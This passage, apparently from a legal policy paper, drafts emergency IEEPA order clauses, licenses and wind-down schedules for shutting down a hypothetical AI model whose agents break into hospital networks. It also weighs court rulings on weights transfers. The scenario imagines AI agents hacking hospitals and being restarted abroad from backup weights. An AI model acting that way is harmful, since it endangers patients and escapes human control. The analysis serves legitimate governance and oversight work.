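Items 3 to 5 start later because most customers, app stores and payment companies will not learn of the order until the morning. If items 1 and 2 have worked, the model will already be off by then. A payment company can comply by suspending the operator's merchant account, and an app store can take down the listing.

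Like the 2020 lists, paragraph (c) does not restrict individual users. Ordinary users pose little danger once the servers are off, and threatening them with IEEPA penalties would give the order's opponents sympathetic plaintiffs. Anyone who uses the model to attack a hospital still commits a crime under other laws.

Full blocking would be shorter:

> This order blocks all property and interests in property of [operator] that are in the United States or that a US person holds. Nobody may transfer, pay out, export, withdraw or otherwise deal in them, or supply funds, goods or services to [operator].

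A block on the operator would take effect on signature, and in the first hour banks would freeze the operator's accounts and the host would stop serving it. There is a good argument for a block because it covers dealings that the drafter forgot. Banks already screen payments against OFAC's list of names, so the freeze would spread through the financial system without anyone having to explain what a designated model is. A block would also put financial pressure on managers who are refusing to cooperate.

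In Case B, a block would hinder the repair. Besides freezing the payroll, it would stop the developer from paying an outside security firm, renting a few isolated chips to test a fix or sending hospitals a tool for removing its agents. Each of these steps would need a license from an office that had just learned of the problem. The list has the same problem to a lesser extent, because testing a repair means running the model, so item 1 needs an exception for supervised tests.

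A block would be legally awkward in Case B as well, because it can freeze only property in which there is a foreign interest. The government can probably connect foreign customers' contracts to the running model, but it would find it much harder to connect them to the office furniture or the payroll account. A bank also could not sort the company's money into foreign and domestic funds overnight.

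The list is therefore the better choice on the first night in both cases, but in Case A officials should also keep a block ready. The operator's staff are all abroad, so freezing its American property would not stop anyone in the United States from being paid. The threat of losing access to American banks might also persuade the managers not to restart the model at home.

### Running the clauses through Cases A and B

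The last row of the table changes one fact in Case B, to show what happens when a developer owns its main data center.

| Where the model runs | Compute clause | Operator clause, as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: rented chips in Virginia | The host must stop it | American customers must stay away |
| Case A: the backup, restarted on a foreign company's chips | Cuts off only American equipment, maintenance and network services | American customers, app stores and payment companies must stay away; the operator itself is out of reach |
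| Case B: rented chips in Texas | The host must stop it, if the foreign interest holds up | The developer must also stop it |
| Case B: the Irish subsidiary's own chips | Very little immediate effect | The developer must make the subsidiary stop it |
| Case B, changed: the developer owns the Texas site | Very little immediate effect | The developer must stop it, with no host to do so if it refuses |

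In Case A, the order works well until the operator looks for new chips. The Virginia host can comply within the hour whether or not the managers abroad agree. But the managers still have the backup, and a foreign cloud company with no American owner or staff has no duty to obey the order. If such a company rented them 200 GB300-generation chips, they could run 50 copies and, on the earlier assumption, 1,500 agents. The order would still keep away American customers who pay, so the operator would lose a quarter of its users. It would not protect a hospital in Ohio from an agent running in another country. For that, officials would have to ask that country's government for help.

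In Case B, the Texas host is the most important party to reach. Its lawyers would ask what is foreign about an order to cut off an American customer from chips in Texas. The answer should be on the order's first page, in the finding that foreign customers hold contracts for access to the model on those machines. Even if the host doubts that this is enough, it is likely to comply, because IEEPA protects it from suit for what it does in good faith and the penalty for defying the order could be twice the value of the transaction.

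Of the developer's 70,000 chips, 10,000 are in Ireland, so an order that missed them would leave a seventh of the developer's capacity running. The compute clause would have almost no effect there, because the subsidiary already owns the chips and banning new deliveries would not switch them off. Item 1 of the operator clause works because the San Francisco parent is a US person and controls the subsidiary. The parent would break the law by letting the Irish servers keep running, even if the order doesn't directly bind anyone in Ireland.

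The same gap would exist in Texas if the developer had bought its chips and built its own data center. Large developers are moving some way in that direction. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* says the company will keep using partners where that is faster and build where designing the parts together gives it an advantage, citing a data center project in Georgia as an example. At such a site, the compute clause would stop deliveries, maintenance and contracted network links. Losing the network links might cut off customers fairly quickly, but the developer could still run fewer agents over an ordinary internet connection. Losing maintenance would take weeks to have an effect, as parts failed.

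A drafter could try to close the gap by adding electricity to the list of services. This would be powerful because a utility can disconnect a large site and is used to obeying government orders. But cutting power would also shut down everything else in the building, including any other companies' computers, and it would fail against a site with its own gas turbines. The specimen therefore leaves electricity out, although the Secretary could still add it by notice for a particular site if the developer refused to stop.

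If the model has no outside host, the order depends on the developer's employees. An engineer with the right password can stop the model even if the managers object, and IEEPA's protection for good-faith compliance also covers that engineer. The managers would each face up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation. If everyone still refused, the government could ask a judge to order the shutdown, but it could not use IEEPA to confiscate the servers.

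## Banning transfers of model weights

Stopping the servers leaves the weights intact, and anyone who gets a copy can start the model again elsewhere. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a data center, can transfer a trillion-weight model of 1,000 GB in a little over 13 minutes. The order therefore needs to ban copying the weights, and a one-hour grace period would be too long.

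The ban on transferring model weights is also the clause most likely to fail in court, because Congress has barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of information, and a file of weights may count as information.

### The weights clause

A specimen could read:

> (a) If a foreign interest described in section 2(a) exists, no person in the United States, and no US person anywhere, may do any of the following, or let a company that person controls do it:
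>
> 1. give the designated model's weights to anyone else in the United States, or copy them to other machines there;
> 2. send the weights to, from or between foreign countries, or let anyone abroad copy them;
> 3. publish the weights.
>
> (b) This section binds a person from the moment that person receives this order or has reason to know of it. A host has one hour to turn off automatic backups.
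>
> (c) A person may copy the weights to preserve evidence in the United States, or to supply them to an official or testing body that the Secretary names.
>
> (d) This section does not restrict what anyone says or writes about the designated model.

Hosts need the hour to stop backups, because cloud systems often copy customers' files to a second site automatically. Everyone else can comply immediately by not transferring the weights.

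The three items are separate because the exemption protects only imports and exports. A copy that moves from Texas to Ohio crosses no border, so the exemption should not block item 1 even if weights are information. Item 2 covers only cross-border transfers. Published weights cross a border as soon as someone abroad downloads them.

In Case A the foreign operator already has a backup at home, so item 2 achieves little beyond stopping the Virginia host from sending copies to others. Item 2 is more useful in Case B, where the only copies are in Texas and Ireland and the order might keep copies from going anywhere else. The operator clause already forbids helping the operator move the model, but it too achieves little if the new machines are abroad.

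### What Congress exempted

Under the exemption in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), the president may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials". The exemption applies "whether commercial or otherwise" and "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress wrote it in two stages, which Judge Scirica (2011) traced in *United States v. Amirnazmi* for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia.

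Before 1988, courts let embargoes block imports of books and magazines as a side effect of keeping dollars from hostile governments. The Treasury's rules on Cuba nominally allowed Americans to import them but required payment into blocked accounts in the United States, where the Cuban seller could not collect the money. Officials also seized shipments of books and magazines from embargoed countries. Congress responded in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which protected publications, films, posters, phonograph records, photographs, microfilms, microfiche, tapes and other informational materials.

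OFAC's 1989 rules read the amendment narrowly, excluding intangible items such as telecommunications transmissions and any material "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction. A New York judge upheld the first exclusion in 1990, when the broadcaster Capital Cities/ABC wanted to show the Pan American Games from Havana. Capital Cities/ABC had agreed to pay $8.7 million, three-quarters of which would go to the games' host organizer.

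Congress overrode that exclusion in 1994 by adding the words about format and medium and putting compact disks, CD ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds on the list. The conference report explained that no embargo should restrict information that the First Amendment protects. But Congress did not change OFAC's rule about unfinished material, and Scirica took this as a sign that Congress accepted it.

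One of the exemption's two exceptions, both of which concern exports, covers items "otherwise controlled for export" under parts of the Export Administration Act of 1979. OFAC's definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information or informational materials*, includes items that come under control after April 30, 1994, so the category can grow. The version for another sanctions program, in *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, refers to items that are "not publicly available", which would strengthen the government's case for blocking transfers of secret weights but weaken it for published ones.

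The government would face two obstacles in using this exception. First, model weights have had no entry on the export control list since BIS rescinded its rule in May 2025. Second, as *OFAC IEEPA ECRA* points out, Congress repealed the 1979 act in 2018, in the broader statute that contains ECRA. The government would argue that the exception now refers to ECRA, which replaced the old act. It would probably win that point, because otherwise Congress would have removed the exception for controlled technology without saying so.

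The other exception covers acts that violate the espionage law (chapter 37 of title 18), such as giving defense secrets to a foreign government. It would be hard to apply to a commercial model unless the developer had trained a version on classified material.

### Whether weights are information

The developer in Case B would start with the text of the exemption, which protects "any" information in any format. A file of numbers is information in the everyday sense, and companies and researchers publish weights for others to download and study, much as they publish data. People need a machine to read weights, but they also need one to read a compact disk. When Congress added CD ROMs to the list in 1994, publishers were already selling software on them.

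The government would reply that everything on the list holds something for people to read, watch or hear. A recording needs a player, but a person still listens to it. Weights are closer to a machine part, as LawAI suggested when it called them functional. Congress was worried about magazines and Cuban posters, and nothing in that history suggests it meant to protect a file whose main use is to run a program.

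*Amirnazmi* is the closest software case, and each side can find some support in it. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer, sold Iran's state petrochemical company a program called ChemPlan, which combined a database of chemical processes with a cost-estimating tool. The first license, in 1997, cost $64,000. A jury convicted him of violating IEEPA, among other crimes, and he received a four-year sentence.

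Under OFAC's rules on Iran, software could be informational material. But ChemPlan's users entered their own figures to get customized reports, and a technician testified that each package was tailored to the buyer. Scirica held that the jury could reasonably have found that the program was not "fully created" when the defendant sold it. On this reading, OFAC may not regulate mass-produced material, but it may regulate material made to one buyer's specifications. Scirica also mentioned the program's "functional utility" to Iran, which the government would quote. But the jury gave no reasons, so it may have thought that ChemPlan was not information at all, or only that it was unfinished.

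OFAC's rule would not help the government block transfers of finished weights, because they exist before anybody sends them and every recipient gets the same file. The rule would help only with a version that the developer was still training for a particular customer.

The rule is also less secure than it was in 2011, when Scirica upheld it under *Chevron*. That doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024 but left in place earlier rulings that relied on it.

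Legion LegalTech argued the developer's side of this question when it sued over the June letter. It alleged violations of both IEEPA and ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), although the government had not relied on IEEPA.

The government has the stronger argument about what Congress intended, but the text of IEEPA better supports the developer. Judges usually start with the text, so a drafter should plan for items 2 and 3 to fail if they rest on IEEPA alone.

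### How judges read "indirectly" in the TikTok cases

The compute and operator clauses don't mention information, but that may not protect them. Commerce's 2020 list of prohibited TikTok transactions didn't restrict videos, yet two federal judges issued three rulings against it. The judges disagreed about what counts as regulating information "indirectly".

| Ruling | What the judge blocked | What makes a ban "indirect" regulation | How an order against a hospital-hacking model would fare |
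|---|---|---|---|
| *TikTok v. Trump*, September 27, 2020 | The app store ban, on the day it was to start | The ban's purpose and effect | Unclear |
| *Marland v. Trump*, October 30, 2020 | The whole list | Its effect, unless that is only tangential | Badly, if the court treats the model's answers like TikTok's videos |
| *TikTok v. Trump*, December 7, 2020 | The whole list | The government's stated goals | Fairly well, if the findings are about break-ins |

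In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, the government argued that it was only regulating dealings between businesses. Judge Nichols (2020) answered in his September ruling that the exemption expressly covers commercial material. He compared TikTok to a news wire, which the statute lists and which also exists mainly to carry information. The government warned that this reading would leave a president unable to stop a foreign power from dominating the country's data services. Nichols thought there was "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the text. He also rejected a claim that the espionage exception covered users' films and photos.

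Three people who made a living from TikTok videos brought the second case, *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Judge Beetlestone held that the government's intended object did not matter. Congress had added "indirectly" in 1988 because courts had been excusing embargoes that stopped books as a side effect. Commerce's list would cut off more than 100 million Americans from a platform with about 700 million users, an effect she did not consider tangential. The government objected that she was creating an "IEEPA-free zone", and she replied that Congress had already created one.

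Nichols took a different view when he ruled on the rest of the list in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). He reasoned that a rule indirectly regulates something only if the regulator is aiming at it. Under his reading, a side effect is an incidental burden, which the exemption allows. To find the aim, he looked at the president's order and the Commerce memo behind the list. The stated goals were to keep Americans' data from China and to keep Chinese propaganda out of the United States. Data and propaganda are both information, so the government lost anyway.

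His example was the *New York Times*. If the newspaper smuggled drugs along with its papers, the government might be able to shut it down without regulating news. But the government could not shut it down to stop the news, even by going after its banks, ink suppliers or web hosts. The imagined crisis is much like the smuggling case, since officials want to stop a model from breaking into hospitals and do not care what else it writes.

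So the findings should describe the break-ins and avoid phrases such as "dangerous outputs". The memo behind the order needs the same care, because Nichols read the whole record and did not let one careful passage near the end outweigh the rest. He also faulted Commerce for ignoring an obvious alternative, a forced sale of TikTok already under negotiation. An AI memo should therefore explain why the operator's weekend repair would not be enough.

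None of these rulings binds a judge in Virginia or Texas, so the order should be drafted with both tests in mind. Items 2 and 3 of the weights clause fail either test if the file counts as information, because they regulate the file directly, whatever their purpose. The IEEPA bans on TikTok also had a national security purpose, and courts still blocked them.

### The model's answers

The model's answers are easier to classify than its weights. They are information, because they are mostly text, images and code, and sending them to a customer abroad looks like an export. The compute clause would stop all of the model's answers.

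The government still has a better defense here than it had for TikTok. An answer does not exist until a customer asks for it, and the model writes it for that customer. If OFAC may regulate material made to one buyer's specifications, it should be able to regulate most answers. For weights, by contrast, the rule about unfinished material helps the developer.

In December, however, Judge Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia criticized the rule because it would allow any ban on, for example, marketing services, even one that was really aimed at information. Judge Beetlestone accepted the distinction between mass-produced and custom-made material but declined to consider whether a TikTok video "exists" before somebody watches it. She asked whether the ban threatened the wide exchange of information. The operator in Case A has 5 million users in 40 countries, and its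 lawyers would argue that a ban on transferring its model weights does threaten that exchange.

About a quarter of the operator's users are in the United States, and the servers are in Virginia. A typical conversation with one of these users involves no import or export, so the exemption would not protect that part of the service.

IEEPA also exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and both judges heard this argument about TikTok. Nichols held that the value must pass between the people communicating, so the money TikTok made as a carrier did not count. A paying customer's chat with a model is different, because the company that takes the money also supplies the replies. Free users would have a somewhat better claim to the exemption.

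The ban on processing payments may be the riskiest part of the service ban. The Treasury let Cuban publications through while blocking payment for them, one of the practices that led Congress to act in 1988. If a court upheld only part of the order and allowed the answers through, the payment ban should fall too.

The order should exempt answers the model has already given. A report it wrote last month is a finished document, and banning people from emailing it to London would not protect any hospital.

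### Weights that are already public

Suppose the developer in Case B had published the model's weights a month before the crisis, and 40,000 people had downloaded them. The hosts in Texas and Ireland could still stop the main service, but the order would do little to control the other copies.

IEEPA's exemption for informational materials is strongest for published weights, because even OFAC's narrow reading protects material that is complete, identical for everyone and widely circulated. A case about cryptocurrency also raises doubt about whether a published file is property that sanctions can reach.

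Tornado Cash is a set of programs that mix many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds, and OFAC sanctioned it in 2022. Some of the programs run automatically on the Ethereum network, and in 2020 the developers permanently gave up the power to change at least 20 of them. In *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that these unchangeable programs were not the "property" of a foreign national or entity, so OFAC could not block them.

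The court reasoned that nobody could own the programs or keep others from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). OFAC's definition of property includes contracts and services, but BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024) notes that the court found that the programs were neither. Willett called OFAC's concerns about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" and left it to Congress to update the law.

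Published weights resemble the Tornado Cash programs in some ways but not in others:

| | Unchangeable Tornado Cash programs | Secret weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone keep others from using them? | No | Yes, the company that holds them | Hardly, once thousands of people have copies |
| Can anyone withdraw them? | No | Yes | Only the copies that person controls |
| What do they run on? | The Ethereum network, without anyone's help | The developer's or host's chips | The chips of whoever has a copy |

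Secret weights differ from the programs in *Van Loon* because developers keep them secret to exclude other people. Published weights are much more like those programs. The government could argue that developers often publish under licenses with conditions, which suggests that they still claim to own something. It could also argue that each copy is a file on a particular person's disk, which that person can delete. But if an American holds the copy outright, the ability to delete it shows only that the American has property, not that a foreigner has an interest in it.

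The ruling binds federal courts in Texas, where the developer's main servers are, so the developer could sue there immediately and cite it. It would not help the developer much against the compute clause, because chips, leases and hosting contracts all have owners. The last row of the table is therefore the most useful one for a drafter. Unlike Tornado Cash, which needs no particular person to run it, a model needs somebody's hardware, and the order can forbid supplying that hardware wherever a foreigner has an interest in it. The order would not cover an American who runs a downloaded copy on chips at home. Officials could ask hosting sites to take the model files down voluntarily, which might slow new downloads but would not remove copies already downloaded.

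Once someone posts the weights publicly, no later order can undo it. The ban on publication has its best chance of doing some good if the President issues it while the weights are still secret, even if a court strikes it down within weeks.

### Three ways to handle the risk

The most cautious option is to omit items 2 and 3 and forbid only services and domestic copying. The order would ban hosting, maintenance and network links for the model but let the weights leave the country. That fits the *New York Times* example well and gives opponents less to attack. But it gives up control over the most important copy, because in Case B the developer could lawfully send the weights to a foreign company with its own chips, as long as no American supplied anything to help run them.

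Alternatively, Commerce could restrict the weights under export control law by sending the developer an is-informed letter the same night. Rozenshtein considered weights the "cleanest fit" for those powers, and ECRA has no exemption for informational materials. The letter might also strengthen the IEEPA clause, because weights under a license requirement are arguably "otherwise controlled for export". It is uncertain whether a letter to one company counts, since the exception refers to particular sections of the repealed act.

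This approach would generally not reach published weights, because the EAR generally do not cover software that its owner has "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", as quoted by LawAI. LawAI also notes that posting non-public data on the internet can itself be an export, so a letter might forbid the first posting of secret weights. The developer would answer that publication takes the weights outside the regulations, and a court would have to decide which rule applies at the moment of upload. Export law also does not cover copies that pass between Americans inside the country. The letter would also need a better stated basis than Lutnick's.

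The remaining possibility is to keep all three items in the IEEPA order and add a severability clause, which tells a court to strike only the invalid part:

> If a court holds any section, paragraph or item of this order invalid, or invalid as applied to any person or transfer, the rest remains in force. I would have issued sections 2 and 3 even without section 4.

Section 4 is the weights clause, and sections 2 and 3 are the compute and operator clauses. The severability clause includes its second sentence because courts commonly ask whether the author would have wanted the rest of the order to stand alone. Including the severability clause has no downside, but it cannot save the part that a court strikes or stop a judge from reading the weights clause as evidence that the whole order aims at information. Nichols looked for the government's goals in all of its papers, and a judge who did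 the same would likely look at a section that forbids publishing a file.

A drafter can combine these approaches. The IEEPA order would contain the service bans, all three items of the weights clause, the severability clause, and a finding that the purpose is to stop the break-ins. The Commerce letter would go out at the same time and repeat the ban on exporting the weights. If a judge then struck items 2 and 3, the servers would stay off and the export ban would still have a separate legal basis. Omitting item 3 would make the order a little safer in court, but on the first night the greater danger is that somebody publishes the weights.

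## Licenses and wind-down periods

The bans on running the model and moving its weights would also stop activities that officials want, such as testing a repair. An IEEPA order normally permits these through licenses. The act lets the president proceed "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", a phrase the Supreme Court quoted in its tariff ruling.

### How a license works

A general license is a permission that anyone who meets its terms can use without applying. A specific license goes to one applicant for one transaction or set of transactions. Under OFAC's *Licensing* rules, the office publishes general licenses on its website, in the Federal Register or in the regulations for each sanctions program. It normally issues specific licenses itself, though the Secretary of the Treasury can also do so.

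Anyone with an interest in a transaction can apply for a specific license, but must name everyone else involved. An applicant who is refused can reapply if the facts change. The rules set no deadline for a decision, which is a serious problem in a crisis. OFAC's policy is to refuse a specific license for anything a general license already covers, so a company that wants extra assurance usually cannot get its own license.

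Licenses often require reports. A company that files late may lose the permission it relied on, and dealings that seemed lawful at the time may become violations. Companies must also keep "a full and accurate record" of each transaction (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *US Treasury Extends Recordkeeping Requirement for Economic Sanctions Compliance to 10 Years*). OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) extended that duty from five years to ten, to match the time the government has to bring a case. OFAC can change or revoke any license at any time, generally without public notice and comment.

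Each program has its own criteria for granting licenses. OFAC puts them in the program's regulations or, if it hasn't written any yet, looks to the executive order. On the first night of an AI emergency there would be no regulations, so the order has to supply the criteria. OFAC's licensing procedures apply only to programs that OFAC runs, so if the president puts the Commerce Department in charge, the order should also adopt those procedures.

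Lawyers sometimes infer from a license that the licensed activity is illegal without one because, as *OFAC a contrario readings* explains, OFAC generally licenses only what it otherwise prohibits. An AI order that licensed customers to email old reports written by the model would therefore imply that the order covers old reports. A sentence rejecting that inference would prevent it.

### Why an ordinary wind-down would defeat the order

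Sanctions often come with a wind-down period, when people may lawfully end existing dealings, and this period can last a long time. On April 6, 2018, OFAC sanctioned Rusal, a large Russian aluminum producer, because of its links to the businessman Oleg Deripaska. On April 23 it issued General License 14, which allowed the "maintenance or wind down" of contracts and operations that predated the sanctions. OFAC's *Publication of Ukraine-Related Web General License 14 and Subsequent Iterations* (2021) lists five extensions of the license.

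| License | Issued | Expiry date | Time added | Notice before the old deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | April 23, 2018 | October 23, 2018 | 183 days | |
| 14A | September 21, 2018 | November 12, 2018 | 20 days | 32 days |
| 14B | October 12, 2018 | December 12, 2018 | 30 days | 31 days |
| 14C | November 9, 2018 | January 7, 2019 | 26 days | 33 days |
| 14D | December 7, 2018 | January 21, 2019 | 14 days | 31 days |
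| 14E | January 16, 2019 | January 28, 2019 | 7 days | 5 days |

Rusal could therefore carry on its existing American business for nine months. According to LexBlog, customers no longer had to put payments they owed Rusal into blocked accounts. OFAC also allowed the company's frozen funds to be spent on the permitted work. The Treasury Department said it granted the November extension because it was still reviewing "complex proposals" to change who controlled the company. On January 27, 2019, a day before the last license was due to expire, OFAC lifted the sanctions.

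The extensions made sense because the Treasury wanted to loosen Deripaska's control over Rusal and did not need the smelters to stop. But in Case B, the same license would allow the Texas cloud company to keep the model running as "maintenance" of its hosting contract, which predates the order, and each extension would give the agents more time to break into hospitals.

The 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, is a better guide because it set separate dates for different activities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) announced the ban on June 20. The Bureau's *Final Determination* (2024), which rested on IEEPA, barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with Americans from July 20 but let it keep sending updates to existing customers until September 29, when a ban on resale also began.

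BIS considered the updates dangerous because the Russian government could make Kaspersky use them to install malicious software. But antivirus software without updates soon stops catching new viruses, so BIS gave customers 101 days to find a replacement. It did not penalize people who kept using the software, but warned that they did so at their own risk. The delay was reasonable because BIS had been studying the danger since 2021 and was concerned about what Russia might do, whereas the hospital-hacking model is already doing damage.

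A different approach is to let selected users back in, as happened after the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models. Two weeks after the ban, Lutnick wrote in a letter that safeguards were adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A list of approved users can keep out customers who might misuse a model. It would do much less in the imagined crisis, where some agents break into networks while working for honest customers. A license to run that model has to limit what the model can connect to, whoever is using it.

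### What stops at once and what gets more time

A drafter can avoid the problem by giving each activity its own deadline. Running the model should end at once. Further training should end at the same time, because engineers have to run a model to train it and because training produces a new, untested version. The order can give customers time to pay old bills, retrieve data, leave contracts and move to another model, since none of this requires a copy to be running.

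In this schedule, hour 0 is when the developer and the host receive the order:

| Time | What ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Running, training and copying the model, with an hour to finish shutting down; sales of access end at noon the next day | Storing evidence, retrieving data, paying for past use |
| 72 hours | Emergency use by hospitals and rescue services | The same |
| 30 days | Data retrieval and payment of old bills | Leaving contracts, moving to another model |
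| 90 days | All remaining wind-down work | Whatever a specific license allows |

Thirty days is a common term for business invoices. Ninety days is slightly less than Kaspersky's customers had, and should be enough for most companies to connect a different model to their software and test it.

Those affected in Case B might include a hospital that uses the model to summarize patient records, a software company that built it into an appointment system for dentists, and the cloud company in Texas.

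| Time | Hospital | Software company | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Cancels the agents' passwords; staff read the records themselves | Switches off the AI features and tells the dentists | Stops the chips running the model and locks the stored weights |
| By 72 hours | Stops using any emergency copy | Confirms that no agent still has access to the dentists' systems | Gives investigators copies of the logs, then may rent the chips to others |
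| By 30 days | Downloads its saved summaries and pays its last bill | Retrieves its data and refunds the dentists | Settles what the developer owes for past use |
| By 90 days | Uses another model or none | Releases a version built on another model | Ends or rewrites the hosting contract |

The software company may have paid for a version of the model trained on dental appointments. It can keep the training examples it supplied, but not the trained version, which counts as a copy under the order's definition. It should also check any replacement it trains on the old model's saved answers, since the Secretary can add a dangerous imitation to the order.

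The cloud provider's main concern is when it can rent out its chips again. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, leaving 60,000 of them idle costs $4.3 million a day. The developer may owe that rent under its contract, but without a product to sell, it may not be able to pay for long. Letting the provider rent to new customers after three days removes a strong financial reason to fight the order.

Companies that prepare for a shutdown will need less time to wind down. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported that the research firm Gartner called the June shutdown the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. Gartner expected more such interventions. HSF Kramer advised businesses to review their supplier contracts and plan for suddenly losing a model they depend on.

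The license should also define which contracts count as existing. The 2026 power grid order applies to transactions "initiated" after its date. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the order doesn't define the word, so a buyer cannot be sure that signing a purchase order before that date counts as initiating the transaction. The Rusal license used a fixed cutoff date, and an AI order can use the hour it takes effect as its cutoff.

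Some customers will always be late, so extensions will be tempting. Allowing the Secretary only one 30-day extension, announced at least two weeks ahead, would spare companies the repeated uncertainty that Rusal's customers faced. The extension should never apply to running or training the model.

### Seven general licenses

The president could sign the order with these licenses attached:

> **(1) Containment and testing.** The operator's staff, of any nationality, and anyone the operator hires may run the designated model to find or repair the fault. They may use up to 400 chips, with no connection to customers or the internet, and must give full access to a tester the Secretary names. **(2) Evidence.** Anyone may store the weights and activity logs and be paid to do so. The operator may send one encrypted copy of the weights from abroad to a custodian in the United States whom the Secretary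 names. Only the Secretary may hold the key. **(3) Security updates.** The operator may distribute software that fixes a security flaw or removes the designated model's agents. It must give the Secretary a copy of each update on release. No update may connect a user to a running copy of the model. **(4) Life-safety use.** For 72 hours, a hospital or emergency service may use an isolated copy if a senior manager certifies that people would otherwise be in danger and that neither staff nor another model can do the work. The copy may only answer text that staff type in. These copies may use up to 24 chips in total. **(5) Wages and legal fees.** If the Secretary blocks the operator's property, banks may still pay its staff at their usual rates, and its lawyers for work on this order. **(6) Government work.** Federal employees and contractors may use the designated model to investigate the break-ins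 or test defenses against them, on machines with no connection to the internet. A named official must approve each use in writing and report it to the Secretary within 24 hours. **(7) Wind-down.** Anyone with a contract signed before this order took effect may retrieve data and pay for past use within 30 days, and may end the contract and move to another model within 90 days. This license does not permit anyone to run or train the designated model. Anyone who uses a license must keep records for ten years and report to the Secretary within ten business days after the license expires. No license implies that an activity it permits would otherwise be unlawful.

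Each license creates an opportunity for abuse:

| License | Possible abuse | Condition that guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment and testing | The operator keeps serving customers and calls it a test | No connection to customers; an outside tester with full access |
| Evidence | Someone starts the model from the stored copy | An outside custodian, who does not have the key |
| Security updates | An update sends users to a copy running abroad | The ban on such connections; the Secretary's copy of each update |
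| Life-safety use | Customers exaggerate their need to keep the model | A manager's signed statement; the limits on time and chips |
| Wages and legal fees | Managers take money out as bonuses or inflated legal bills | Usual pay rates; fees only for work on the order |
| Government work | An agency keeps the model for routine work after everyone else has lost it | The limit on purpose; a named official who answers for each use |
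| Wind-down | The host keeps the model running to honor an old contract | The last sentence of the license |

The testing license matters most, because without it nobody could lawfully repair the model. Unlike the June letter, it covers foreign engineers from the start. Engineers in London could work on the test machines remotely, as long as the connection is separate from the internet and they don't copy the weights. If the developer can't set up such a connection quickly, the engineers may have to fly to Texas.

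Investigators need the weights and logs to learn why the agents broke into hospitals, and prosecutors may need them for a trial. Without the evidence license, a developer that moved the Irish copy to the United States to preserve it would violate the ban on sending weights across borders. The update license prevents a similar unintended effect of the operator clause, which forbids distributing software made for reaching the model. An update that removes the agents from a hospital's computers could easily be part of that software.

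The life-safety license is the hardest to defend, because the case for a full stop on the first night applies to isolated copies too. But losing the model mid-shift could harm a patient at a hospital that relies on it, and the purpose of the order is to protect hospitals. A copy that only answers typed questions on isolated machines cannot itself enter another network, though staff still have to check its advice. At the earlier estimate of 30 conversations per four chips, 24 chips could handle 180 at once, using 0.04 percent of the developer's capacity in Texas. That won't be enough if hundreds of hospitals apply, but most should be able to manage with staff or another company's model.

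In Case B, the fifth license would have no effect on the first night, because an order that only lists prohibited transactions would not block payroll. The license is included in case officials later freeze the company's assets. Government work needs a license because federal investigators will want to study the model and will rely on outside contractors. OFAC programs often exempt official business, but a broader exemption here would let the government keep a powerful tool it had just taken away from everyone else.

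### Charging for a license

A president might want to let the developer restart the model in return for a share of its revenue, such as 10 percent. *Learning Resources* almost certainly rules this out, even if the payment is called a license fee, because the Supreme Court treated raising revenue as the defining feature of a tax.

At the argument in November 2025, Justice Gorsuch asked whether the president could relabel the tariffs as licenses, according to Good Morning America (2025). Good Morning America reported two days later that the administration's lawyers had called license fees and tariffs "economically equivalent". They meant this to support the tariffs, but now that the Court has ruled against the tariffs, the comparison is an argument against the fees.

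The government's best precedent for charging license fees is *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), in which the Court allowed them on imported oil. But that case was about section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which has broader wording than IEEPA and mentions duties. The majority in *Learning Resources* refused to extend the ruling to IEEPA. A charge on the developer's sales to foreigners could also fail because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

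Trump read the ruling in much the same way on the day it was issued. He said that he could still issue licenses but had "not the right to charge a license fee", and complained that nobody had ever heard of such a thing (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2026). Congress had already written that rule for export controls in 50 U.S.C. § 4815(c), which bars the government from charging a fee to consider an export license application.

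The administration has found a way to collect money from some exporters anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains that certain chips sold to China are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States for a security review, so the government charges a 25 percent import tariff on them under section 232. An essay in Lawfare argues that revenue-sharing tied to export licenses is still a forbidden fee, and a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would ban any such payment as a condition of a license. The tariff wouldn't work for the developer in Case B, because its model was made in California and never goes through customs.

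A charge that only covers the cost of testing the repaired model is easier to defend, because the developer would be paying for a service. But the order can avoid the argument by having the developer pay an outside tester directly, so that no money goes to the Treasury. The Secretary should choose the tester, since a company might pick a lenient one. If the government profited from each license, officials might also let a dangerous model back too early or keep a safe one under license longer than necessary.

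### When to lift the order

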